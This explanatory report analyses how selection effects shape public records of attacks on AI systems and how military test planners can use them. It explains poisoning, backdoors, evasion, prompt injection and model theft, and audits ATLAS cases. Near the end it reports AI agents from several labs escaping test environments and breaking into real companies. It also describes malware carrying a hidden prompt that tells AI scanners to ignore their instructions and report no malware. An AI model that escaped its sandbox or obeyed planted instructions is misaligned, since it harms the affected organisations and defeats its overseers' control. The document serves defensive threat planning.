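# Selection effects in the public record of attacks on AI systems, and how to plan for threats with that record

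## What the public record of attacks on AI is and why threat planners use it

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system err, give up information or work for someone other than its owner, by exploiting the way it learns from data and responds to input. Researchers, companies and volunteers publish accounts of such attacks in catalogues, incident databases and threat reports, which together make up the public record. The accounts describe either incidents, which are attacks that real adversaries carried out against systems in use, or exercises, which are attacks that researchers or red teams (testers who play the adversary) carried out to show that the attacks work.

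People who plan tests of military AI systems use this record because they have to choose which attacks to run against a system before it enters service, usually with no history of attacks on that system. The record is also unclassified, so a contractor, a government test team and an outside reviewer can all argue from the same evidence.

### The kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the most widely used vocabulary for these attacks. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks partly by when the attacker acts and what the attacker controls. It leaves out break-ins to the computers that host a model, which fall under ordinary cybersecurity.

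In a poisoning attack, attackers tamper with the training data, or with the model itself, before the system enters use, to change how the finished model behaves. For example, if a developer trains a vehicle recogniser partly on photographs from the web, an adversary that posts many pictures of its own rocket launchers captioned as lorries may teach the model to overlook them. Poisoning predates the current generation of AI. Vassilev and colleagues date the first attacks to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

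A backdoor is behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The same vehicle recogniser might label every vehicle correctly except those with a yellow square painted on the roof, which it labels civilian. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this, because none of the test pictures has a yellow square. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to control both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

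In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the finished model gets it wrong, without needing access to training. For example, small changes to a stop sign can make an image classifier label it as a speed limit sign. In the NIST taxonomy, the altered input stays close to the original, and people often cannot see the change. The Pentagon's definition, in the manual on testing AI systems described below, covers any deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system into an inaccurate result. That includes using a camouflage net or a plywood decoy to fool a detector, so planners should decide which definition to use before counting cases.

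Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text. Attackers place instructions in text that the model reads so that it obeys them. For example, an analyst might ask an assistant to summarise a batch of web pages, one of which contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to leave out any mention of a certain brigade. The NIST taxonomy separates this indirect route, in which the instruction arrives inside a document or web page, from attacks that the user types in directly.

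Model theft, called model extraction in the technical literature, targets the model's own parameters and design. An adversary with access to a classifier can send it thousands of pictures, record its answers and train a copy on the pictures and answers. The loss is partly commercial, but the adversary can also use the copy to test evasion attacks in private.

### The main public records

ATLAS, which the non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains, is the record that comes closest to a planner's needs. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI-enabled systems, and the matching defences. Its entries include techniques (ways of attacking), mitigations (defences) and case studies, each of which describes one attack from an incident or an exercise.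 Anyone in the community can propose an entry, and MITRE now issues updates monthly. Readers can filter techniques by maturity to tell emerging threats from established ones.

What the catalogue covers depends partly on who contributes to it. Cunningham and Dotter thank sixteen organisations for their part in the latest phase of work, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group and Siemens. That phase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and its stated achievements include wider coverage of language models and agents (AI systems that take actions by themselves). This focus is sensible for banks and software companies, but it means the catalogue has been growing fastest around office and customer-service systems. A planner working on a target recogniser should not expect equal depth on that subject.

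According to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, the AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part, whether or not there was an attacker. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, cite its entries on an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that set off a crash, and a face recognition system that contributed to a wrongful arrest. The database therefore covers much more than attacks by real adversaries, but it also leaves some attacks out. A poisoned model that has not yet misbehaved in public would not qualify, because it has harmed nobody. Volunteers supply the material, mostly news articles, and human editors sort it. Mengesha and colleagues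 counted 1,460 incidents drawn from 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of those submissions.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It also relies on the news, but software gathers the reports. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort each cluster into incidents (an AI system led to one of a listed set of harms), hazards (it could plausibly have done so) or neither. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. The incident count is about six times that of the volunteer database, and much of the gap probably comes from the method. The software groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that is covered again a month later can be counted as a new event.

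The AI Vulnerability Database, run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, catalogs weaknesses in AI systems. It holds vulnerabilities, each with an identifier and a short description, and reports, which document concrete examples. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its public site, and only two of the reports were from after 2023. The entries cover ethics and performance as well as security. One report describes a model that rates the mood of a text and gave the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" different scores for different countries, which is a real defect but not an attack.

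Vendors' threat reports follow no common rule for which cases to include. A company describes activity that it saw on its own services or in its customers' networks and was willing to discuss. Mengesha and colleagues cite several of these reports from Google, OpenAI and IBM, with titles such as *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* and *Disrupting Malicious Uses of Our Models*. Those reports are about people who use AI to attack others rather than about attacks on AI, so a planner who takes a figure from a vendor's report needs to check which kind of attack the figure covers.

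These records cover different things, so their totals cannot be added together. ATLAS catalogues ways of attacking, the two news-based databases count harms whether or not an attacker was involved, and the vulnerability database counts flaws that attackers may never have exploited. A larger number in any one of them does not necessarily mean more attacks. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people notice and report them, how widely people use AI systems, and how often harm occurs for a given amount of use. Krawczyk and colleagues add that many attacks on AI go unreported.

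### What a threat plan decides

The threat plan is the part of a test plan that specifies which attacks to test against and how much to test. The planner has to choose the attacks, the attacker and the number of days, and each choice limits the others.

Choosing the attacker mostly means deciding how much the adversary knows and can access. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the adversary has full knowledge of the model, its settings and its training data, from black-box attacks, in which the adversary can do little more than send inputs and read the answers. They call black-box attacks the most practical, and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against a worst-case adversary. Testing the same system against these two kinds of attacker can produce very different results, so a plan that lists "evasion" without specifying the attacker's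 knowledge and access is incomplete.

Test days are scarce, and different attacks require different kinds of testing. Testers can try evasion on a range with the finished system. To look for poisoning, they must examine the training data and where it came from, which requires access that someone must secure long before the test. Pentagon rules require the program manager to ensure that operational and live fire testers get the training data and the model's technical specifications, and direct the testers to help write that access into the contract. A program that leaves poisoning out of its early threat plan may find at test time that it has no right to the data it needs.

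Two US documents bear most directly on the choice of attacks. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (DoW Manual 5000.103), from the Department of War, as the Department of Defense is now named in its manuals, has been in force since 25 February 2026. It covers cyber testing by contractors and the government while a system is still in development. Test plans must include all relevant techniques "used by threat actors", identified from open, commercial and government intelligence sources, and must account for the adversary's "most likely and most dangerous courses of action". The working group that plans the testing must ask the intelligence services for support and base its risk assessments on the adversary's capability, opportunity and motive. Those assessments should inform future testing but not limit it.

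Open sources are an approved input, which is one reason ATLAS and similar catalogues appear in threat plans. Read strictly, though, techniques "used by threat actors" are only those seen in incidents, so an attack known only from exercises would have to enter the plan as one of the most dangerous courses of action. Planners can judge which courses are most dangerous from their consequences, but to judge which are most likely they need some estimate of how often attacks happen. The public record has the most influence on that second judgement, although it is least useful there.

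The other document is the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing tries a system under realistic conditions of use, and live fire testing examines how well it survives attack and how lethal it is. Live fire testing of an AI system must include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures are more mature, so it does not cover prompt injection. Its glossary defines "extraction" as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, which is not an attack on a model. The nearest term to model theft is "interrogation", defined as questioning a system to obtain information.

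| Attack | When the attacker acts | AI entry in the 2026 cyber manual's list of attack surfaces | 2024 live fire rule for AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoning | Before use | Named, for training data and model parameters | Named |
| Backdoor | Before use, then again to show the trigger | Not named separately from poisoning | Not named separately from poisoning |
| Evasion | During use | Not named; falls under "other attacks" | Named |
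| Prompt injection | During use | Not named | Outside the manual's scope |
| Model theft | During use | Named, as model extraction | "Interrogation" comes closest |

So if a system falls under the live fire rule, a planner cannot drop poisoning just because few cases are on record. The record can still affect how many days the planner sets aside for poisoning.

Broader Department of Defense policies underlie these manuals. *DoDI 5000.98* (2024) sets the rules for operational and live fire testing in general. It took over that subject from *DoDI 5000.89* (2020), which the new cyber manual still implements. *DoDM 5000.99* (2024) gives the procedures for survivability and lethality testing, and *DoDM 5000.100* (2024) explains how to write the operational and live fire parts of a program's master test plan. For large programs, the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Major Capability Acquisition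 (MCA)* adds that the master plan should use the system's official threat assessment to set up a realistic test environment, and should show performance against the threats described in a document that an intelligence agency has validated. Public sources supplement that assessment but do not replace it.

These references may soon be out of date. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that as of March 2026 the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon testing policies by the end of the year. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no replacement for either instruction through April 2026, but it omits the February cyber manual, so the Pentagon's directives website is a safer place to check.

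### The problem for planners

Planners who want to know which attacks are most likely can consult the public record, but it contains only the attacks that somebody noticed, recognised as attacks and chose to reveal. The chance that an attack reaches the record, called its inclusion probability, differs between kinds of attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that comparable systems suffer fifty prompt injections and fifty poisonings in a year, and that a prompt injection has a one in five chance of reaching the record while a poisoning has a one in a hundred chance. The record would gain about ten prompt injections, and about 60% of the time it would gain no poisonings. A planner who assumed that rarely recorded attacks are rare would then give nearly all the test days to prompt injection, although the two attacks are equally common. The opposite error is to assume that any unrecorded attack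 is probably common because the best attackers leave no trace. If only two poisonings had taken place, the record would show none 98% of the time, so an empty record is weak evidence for the smaller number, favouring two poisonings over fifty by a factor of about 1.6. Treating an empty record as a sign of hidden attacks reverses the direction of the evidence, and the same reasoning could justify any number of test days for any imaginable attack.

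## Trace the steps between an attack and a public entry

An attack enters the public record only after several people, usually in different organisations, have each acted on it. In an appendix to their paper on incident monitoring, Mengesha and colleagues describe this path as a funnel of six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. They designed the funnel for harms from AI in general, so the attribution filter needs a small change to fit deliberate attacks.

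### The six filters

An attack is lost at the detection filter if nobody notices that anything went wrong. Detection depends mostly on what the organisation running the system monitors and how often it checks the system's answers against the truth. If a vehicle recogniser misses a rocket launcher and nobody finds the launcher by other means, nobody will notice the miss. The attacker also has some influence. A careful attacker will choose a method with no symptoms, such as a backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared, or one that resembles ordinary error, such as an evasion attack that causes a few extra misses. Failed attacks also tend to go unnoticed, because operators have no reason to look twice at an altered picture that the recogniser labels correctly.

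Mengesha and colleagues use "attribution" to mean recognising that the harm was an AI failure. In an attack, somebody must also recognise that the failure was deliberate. Whether anyone does depends on who investigates, which may be the operator's staff, the developer or a hired security firm, and on whether they can see the inputs and the training data. The investigators have to rule out fog, a faulty sensor and poor training data, which are usually more likely explanations. If the developer retrains the model and the errors go away, nobody may learn that there was an attack.

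Somebody must then record the attack, and the record must survive. The system's owner controls this through its rules on what to log and how long to keep it. If a drone overwrites its imagery after each sortie, investigators have little to examine. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone formally naming the pattern.

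Next, the record has to reach someone who makes it public. The owner usually decides first whether to publish, but a security firm, a researcher, a regulator or a journalist may also know enough to do so. Legal duties to report do not necessarily make an incident public. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but according to Mengesha and colleagues nobody has a mandate to pool or publish those reports. The laws in California and, from 2027, New York cover only a handful of developers and do not require public disclosure. Governments suppress incidents linked to terrorism for reasons of national security, and Mengesha and colleagues give these incidents a moderate chance of inclusion. An attack on a military system in service probably has a lower chance, because the operator, the investigators and the officials who could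 release the account all work under the same secrecy rules.

At the capture filter, the people or software behind a database have to pick up the published account. *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) compared nine collections as they stood in June 2024. Six drew on news media, three took direct submissions and only one used anonymous reports. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit articles they happen to read, although some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search in other languages. An attack that gets no press coverage, or coverage only in a language few contributors read, may well be missed at this step.

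Double counting in the OECD monitor also happens at this filter, and it can be large. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend, three individual cases remained.

Finally, the editors decide whether the account fits the database's scope. Bieringer and colleagues propose a definition of an AI security incident that includes potential compromises, so a vulnerability or a red team's result could qualify. They add that a stricter definition may be desirable later. Scope is the easiest filter for an outsider to check, because the main databases publish their definitions.

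### The formula and a worked example

Each filter lets through only some of the attacks that reach it. It is convenient to merge recording with disclosure, and capture with scope, which gives:

expected entries = attacks × P(detection) × P(attribution, if detected) × P(disclosure, if attributed) × P(entry, if disclosed)

In an invented example, adversaries carry out 1,000 attacks in a year and the four probabilities are 0.2, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Owners notice 200 of the attacks, investigators recognise 100 of those as deliberate, 25 become public, and 20 become entries. The inclusion probability is the product of the four probabilities, 0.02.

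The inclusion probability can't exceed the smallest of the four numbers. If owners notice one attack in a hundred, 990 of the 1,000 attacks stay out of the record even when owners publish everything they find.

Each probability has to be conditional on the stage before, because attacks that are hard to notice are often hard to recognise as well. Suppose half of the 1,000 attacks are crude and half are careful. Owners notice 40% of the crude attacks, and investigators recognise half of those as attacks. Owners notice 4% of the careful attacks, and investigators recognise 10% of those. Investigators then recognise 100 crude attacks and 2 careful ones, or 46% of the 220 that owners noticed. A planner who averaged the two recognition rates over all attacks would get 30% and expect only 66 recognised attacks, about a third too few. Mengesha and colleagues point out that biases at different stages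 multiply. Here, careful attacks are ten times less likely to be noticed and, once noticed, five times less likely to be recognised, so they are fifty times less likely to get through both stages.

The count of public entries alone is not enough to calculate how many attacks took place. The table below compares the worked example with two other invented years, which differ only in the number of attacks and how often owners noticed them.

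| | Few attacks, mostly noticed | Worked example | Many attacks, rarely noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 250 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that the owner notices | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Noticed | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Recognised as attacks (0.5) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Made public (0.25) | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Entries (0.8) | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The chance of finding exactly 20 entries is about 9% in all three years, so a planner can learn almost nothing from a count of 20 about which year produced it. Better access to the owners' files would not help much either, because the three years look the same once somebody notices an attack. To tell them apart, a planner needs evidence from outside the record, either on how many attacks adversaries attempt or on how often owners notice attacks of that kind. A red team can provide evidence on how often owners notice by attacking a system without warning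 its operators.

The count of 20 is also an average. If each attack passes or fails independently of the others, the worked example would produce between 12 and 28 entries in about 19 out of 20 years. The range is wider if attacks come to light in batches.

### Why people reveal attacks or keep quiet

The owner of a system often has more to lose than to gain by publicly reporting an attack on it. Publishing may put off customers, give evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and confirm to the attacker that the attack worked. AI adds another reason for secrecy. Bieringer and colleagues point out that details such as a model's design and settings may affect how vulnerable it is but may also be the company's intellectual property.

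Some owners will tell an insurer or a regulator in confidence about attacks they would not make public. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, urges insurers to build a shared database that combines public reports with private data from policyholders. It also recommends mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, clearer rules on liability, and a voluntary, anonymised reporting system at NIST, like NASA's for aviation safety. The shared database would help threat planners only if insurers let outsiders use it.

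Outsiders who find a weakness in a product have more reason to publish, because doing so advertises their skill. According to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), the security firm Varonis found the flaw in November, Google fixed it the following June, and the story came out in July. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. A flaw like this can become public even if no attacker uses it, while the owner might never disclose a real attack on the same product.

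### Which victims commercial threat reports cover

*A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) argues that marketing shapes the public record of ordinary hacking, because security firms publish free reports mainly to sell paid intelligence and protection. Buyers cannot easily measure how well a firm would protect them, so firms use detailed accounts of dramatic break-ins to show that their staff are capable. Based on public statements, earlier research and one interview with a threat researcher, the paper finds that a novel technique, a prominent victim and a prominent attacker each help an operation get into a report. It predicts that commercial reports will neglect attacks on charities, activists and journalists, because these groups can rarely pay for protection and attackers can often reach them with cheap methods.

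To test this, they collected all the public reports they could find on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. Of the commercial reports, 82 (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and only 22 (about 4%) made it their main subject. Only eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. By 2018, the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had found the infrastructure of such spyware in 51 countries. In 35 of the 40 cases where commercial reports on attacks against civil society named a state, it was China, Russia or Iran. The independent reports also named Ethiopia, Mexico and five other states absent from the commercial ones.

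A share of 13% does not by itself show underreporting, because nobody knows the true share. The best evidence comes from a case study of APT28, a hacking group that US prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence. Civil society made up 21% of the targets in one of its campaigns, just behind governments at 24%, and the security firm SecureWorks put the share at 36% in another. Yet of 57 commercial reports on the group, only 15 mentioned civil society and only two gave it priority. These figures do not give an inclusion probability, because they compare shares of targets with shares of reports, but they suggest that the reports understate how often APT28 goes after civil society. None of the five commercial reports on Tropic Trooper, a lesser-known group in the same study, mentioned civil society, although one listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among its technical evidence.

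Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot prove that commercial incentives caused the pattern, and that independent centres are themselves biased towards civil society. Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, whose reports were the starting point for all three of the study's cases. Zeltser, a practitioner, told Cybersecurity Dive that firms sometimes just concentrate on the areas they know best, and that society should look to government if it wants the gaps filled. This more innocent explanation would still leave the same gaps in the record.

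The study covers ordinary hacking only up to 2018, so its percentages do not carry over to attacks on AI. Security firms probably have the same incentive when they publish on AI, since they still have products to sell. Planners should expect vendors' reports to favour new techniques against well-known products over old techniques against obscure customers. The focus on China, Russia and Iran matters less to an American planner, whose threat plan probably covers those countries anyway.

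### The laboratory disclosures of 2026

Disclosures by AI laboratories between July and September 2026 show how much the public record depends on whether the owner chooses to report an incident. AI agents were the intruders in these cases, not the targets, so none of them belongs in a count of attacks on AI. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a review of 141,006 of the company's test runs had found break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the break-in.

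Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, during tests run by an outside evaluator, Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular says it notified the laboratories concerned in late July, but Google confirmed the break-ins only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026), Google said it did not need to announce the break-ins because its safety checks had worked. Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, but the order of events does not show that one company's disclosure caused another's.

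Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues lay behind the Gemini break-ins and similar cases at other laboratories. Related cases like these can come to light together, and the year in which they do will look worse than the years around it even if the underlying rate has not changed. Entries can also be dated later than the events they describe. The OECD monitor's entry on the Claude cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, but the events took place between April and July. A planner who sorts entries by date would place the earliest events at least four months too late.

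## Sort the entries into real attacks and exercises, and find how each was noticed

Every attack in the public record got past all the filters between the attacker and the database, and the published account often contains clues about how. Planners can collect those clues with an audit, recording the same facts about each entry. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is the best place to start, because the whole catalogue is one data file that labels each case study "Incident" or "Exercise". The counts below come from release 2026.07, whose newest entries date from 31 July 2026. Planners should repeat the counts on the current release.

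### The audit sheet

The sheet has one row for each entry and a column for each of these questions.

1. Is it an incident or an exercise? The answer depends on who attacked and why, not on whether the systems were real. In January 2026 the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a doctored add-on for ClawdBot, an AI assistant, and 16 people ran it within eight hours. He used his access only to warn them, so the case is an exercise even though it reached real users.
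2. Who found it? If the owner did, the owner has some way of noticing that kind of attack. If a security firm did, the owner may have had none.
3. What gave it away? Record the symptom itself, such as a burst of uploads or missing money. Where the account gives no symptom, write "unknown", because a guess in this column will later look like a finding.
4. How long did it run before anyone noticed? The start is rarely certain, so most answers will begin with "at least". Slow discoveries are also missing from recent years. If attacks of some kind take three years on average to come to light, and are equally likely to do so at any moment, only about 15% of those begun in the past year will have surfaced.
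5. Who published it, and when? Keep the date of the attack separate from the date of the entry. MITRE dates the activity of Storm-2139, a group that built tools for getting around the safeguards on Microsoft's AI service, to December 2024, but added the case in June 2026. Note any other database that holds the same event, too. Four ATLAS case studies cite entries in the AI Incident Database, so a planner who pooled the two would count those events twice.
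6. Did the attack work? At least three of the ATLAS incidents failed. A hacker planted a destructive prompt in an Amazon programming assistant, but a syntax error stopped it from running. Some phishing pages fooled one image model, but other parts of the same detector caught them. A malware sample carried a prompt injection that fooled none of the models its finders tried. These cases do not give a failure rate, because failed attacks seldom reach the record.

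The last column gives a judgement of the smallest change by the attacker that would have removed the symptom. If that change would have been easy for the attacker, the record is a poor guide to how often quieter versions of the attack happen, though this is not evidence that they do happen.

ATLAS has fields for the type of case, the attacker, the target, the reporter and the date. The analyst has to find the symptom, the duration and the result by reading the description and, preferably, the original reports it links to.

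### What the ATLAS file contains

| Case studies in release 2026.07 | Incidents | Exercises | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 18 | 50 | 68 |
| In the catalogue by October 2025 | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| Added since | 8 | 27 | 35 |
| With the evasion label, among the first 38 by number | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| With the label for poisoned training data, among the first 38 by number | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Exercises outnumber incidents by nearly three to one, so a planner who counts case studies without sorting them is mostly counting researchers' work. Sorting also narrows the gap between evasion and poisoning. Evasion outnumbers poisoning by sixteen to three among the first 38 case studies, but by only four to two among the incidents in that group.

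The two poisoning incidents are the flood of doctored files on VirusTotal and the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. The four evasion incidents are the camera hijack in China, a man in a wig who fooled ID.me's identity checks, the phishing pages, and ProKYC, a tool that criminals can buy to fool face checks with fake video. The descriptions of the seven later incidents mention no tampering with training data. One of the seven, the malware sample with the prompt injection, is also an attempt at evasion, and counting it would bring the evasion total to five.

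Six or seven cases are too few to show that evasion is more common than poisoning. If both kinds were equally likely to appear in the record, a split at least as uneven as four to two would occur 69% of the time. None of the 68 case studies has a military AI system as its target. Three of the four evasion incidents concern checks on people's faces or identity papers.

Planners also need to check MITRE's labels against their own definitions. For example, MITRE labels as an incident a 2020 case in which researchers at the security firm spiderSilk got into the source code of the face recognition company Clearview AI through a badly configured server. By the test in the first column, that case is not an attack by a real adversary.

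Seven other incidents did not exploit the way an AI system learns or responds to input. In four of them, attackers used stolen credentials, unprotected servers or malicious software packages. In one, attackers hid ordinary malware in model files, and in two, malware used a commercial language model as a tool. Without these seven and the Clearview case, about ten of the 18 incidents remain, and one or two of those are arguable. Break-ins to the computers around a model still matter to a test team, but they belong in the cyber part of the plan.

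Searching the file for a word is riskier still. Eight case studies have "poison" in the title, but only four concern training data or a model's parameters. The other four concern tools, add-ons and templates that attackers or researchers had doctored. Searching only for poisoned training data would also miss four exercises among the first 38 case studies. These exercises tamper with a finished model to change its behaviour, or describe how an attacker could, and MITRE files that under a separate technique.

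### What the maturity labels mean

MITRE gives each technique a maturity label based on the strength of the evidence for it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. A technique is "Feasible" if researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting, and "Demonstrated" if a red team or a demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI system. It is "Realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

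Under the definition, a single incident is enough to label a technique "Realized", no matter how old the incident is or how many systems are at risk. Poisoning of training data would qualify through the 2016 Tay incident alone, and would get the same label as a technique that criminals use every day.

A less used technique can even be more likely to get the "Realized" label than a more common one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adversaries use one technique five times a year and that each use has a one in five chance of reaching the record. The chance that at least one case appears within the year, which would make the technique "Realized", is 67%. If they use another technique fifty times a year, but each use has a one in five hundred chance of reaching the record, that chance is about 10%.

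A label can also rest on weak evidence. MITRE rates the technique of acquiring public AI artifacts, such as models and datasets, as "Realized". Of the first eleven incidents in the file, only the Clearview case is linked to that technique. The attackers in that case were researchers, and MITRE's text for that step describes only what adversaries "could have downloaded". Unless a later incident also supports the label, it isn't based on any known adversary's use of the technique. The narrower technique of collecting datasets, which MITRE lists under the same heading, is only "Demonstrated", so planners should look up the label of the exact technique they intend to test.

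"Realized" is still the closest match to the techniques "used by threat actors" that the Department of War's cyber manual requires in a test plan. It is a good reason to include a technique, but a rating of "Feasible" or "Demonstrated" is a poor reason to leave one out, because it means only that no incident has reached MITRE. Attackers may have used the technique without anyone noticing.

### Who fills the catalogue

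The catalogue contains only incidents that somebody chose to write up. Of the 17 incidents with a named reporter, security researchers reported ten and Ukraine's computer emergency team reported one. Five technology organisations whose AI products or software the attackers exploited reported the other six. Microsoft reported two of these, and ID.me, Amazon, Anthropic and PyTorch, an open-source AI software project, reported one each. No hospital, bank or armed force is among the named reporters.

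The absence of banks is notable because banks help write the catalogue. Five of the sixteen organisations that Cunningham and Dotter thank are banks: Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered. Banks may have suffered few attacks on their AI systems, or they may not have disclosed the attacks they suffered.

The material also reflects the contributors' interest in language models. Cunningham and Dotter write that the first scripts this work produced for imitating attackers covered prompt injection against company chatbots. Six of the 23 exercises in the catalogue by October 2025 describe a prompt injection, as do at least 14 of the 27 that MITRE has added since. Only one incident includes a prompt injection labelled as such, and the injection did not work.

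The contributors' influence is only one possible explanation. Outsiders cannot match entries to contributors, because MITRE names who carried out or reported each attack but not who submitted the case study. Language models have also become far more common, and researchers can test a public chatbot from a desk, whereas few can obtain a missile seeker. A few prolific researchers also affect the record. The security blog Embrace the Red accounts for five of the 50 exercises, and Microsoft's staff for another five.

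The same caution applies to growth. The catalogue doubled between October 2025 and July 2026, but seven of the 35 new cases took place in 2024. The doubling measures how fast MITRE and its contributors write up cases, not how fast attacks are increasing.

### Five incidents in the audit sheet

| Incident | Who found it | How long it ran | Who published it | Did it work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
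| VirusTotal poisoning (2020) | McAfee's researchers | Unknown | ATLAS, which cites no other account | Partly: security vendors mislabelled files, but the effect on their detectors is unknown |
| Camera hijack in China (from 2018) | Unknown; Ant Group is the named reporter | Unknown | The Wall Street Journal | Yes, for $77 million |
| Tay (2016) | Microsoft | Less than a day | Microsoft and the press | Yes |
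| ShadowRay (from 2023) | The security firm Oligo | At least seven months | Oligo | Yes |
| Malware with a prompt injection (2025) | The security firm Check Point | No known use against a victim | Check Point | No |

People use VirusTotal to share and check suspicious files, and security companies learn from the uploads. McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that many samples of it had arrived on the site within a short time. The samples all had the same compile time, the moment a program is built from its source code, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. Somebody had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to make mutants of one real sample. Most of the mutants would not run, yet several security vendors began to classify them as the ransomware.

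The burst of uploads exposed the attack, and the shared compile time pointed to a single source. The attacker could easily have removed both clues by uploading a few files a week and varying the compile times. Making the files run would have taken more work. The attacker and the motive are unknown. Somebody who was only trying out metame could have left the same traces, so the label "poisoning" depends on a guess about intent.

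In the camera hijack, two people bought personal details and high-quality photographs of other people's faces on an online black market. They used software to turn the photographs into videos in which the eyes blinked. They fed the videos to a face recognition service at the Shanghai tax office through modified phones, on which a virtual camera app replaced the real camera. The service accepted the two as the people in the photographs. They set up a shell company and sent fake invoices through the tax system.

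MITRE does not record what exposed the scheme, so the third column is "unknown". The theft itself probably did, since $77 million in false invoices leaves victims and paperwork. If so, the attackers could have stayed hidden by stealing much less. A spy could have used the same trick just to read tax records, leaving no financial loss to investigate. The face recognition service appears to have given no warning, although a better account of the case might show otherwise.

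Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter and let it learn from its conversations with users. People from the web forum 4chan coordinated to send it abusive messages and also used a command that made it repeat whatever they said. Tay soon produced similar abuse in conversations with other users, and Microsoft took it down within 24 hours of launch. Some of the abuse may have been repetition rather than learning, but according to MITRE the attack skewed the data Tay learned from.

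Tay's offensive posts exposed the attack publicly and immediately. To keep it hidden, the attackers would have had to teach Tay something that nobody would find shocking, such as a slight preference for one brand or a false claim about an obscure subject. They had no reason to hide it, because they apparently wanted to embarrass Microsoft. Attacks that aim at publicity are almost certain to enter the public record, so Tay is weak evidence about poisoners who want the model to stay in service.

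ShadowRay is Oligo's name for a series of break-ins to computers running Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work over many machines. Ray's interface for submitting jobs doesn't check for a password, so anyone who can reach it can run code on those machines, and the default settings may leave it open to the internet. Oligo found that attackers had been exploiting exposed systems for at least seven months. They had installed cryptocurrency miners on some of them and opened remote connections for themselves. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, says the missing password check is a design decision and disputes that it is a vulnerability. Some automated scans leave out disputed vulnerabilities, which probably helped the attacks continue.

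MITRE does not report what first led Oligo to the break-ins. The most conspicuous trace is the mining, which uses expensive processors heavily and can show up in electricity and cloud bills. An intruder who only copied a model, or who replaced it with a doctored version, would have given the owners much less to notice. The researchers saw passwords and access tokens on the exposed systems, including tokens for Hugging Face. MITRE says those tokens could have let an intruder replace a victim's models, but does not report that anyone observed this. A planner who is worried about poisoning should read this entry most closely, because the intruders had the access a poisoner needs and the record does not show whether any of them used it that way.

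In 2025 Check Point found malware named Skynet that contained instructions meant for a language model. They told any AI tool examining the file to ignore its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point tested these instructions on several models, and they did not work. The rest of the program also looked unfinished, since it gathered files from the victim's computer but only displayed them without sending them anywhere.

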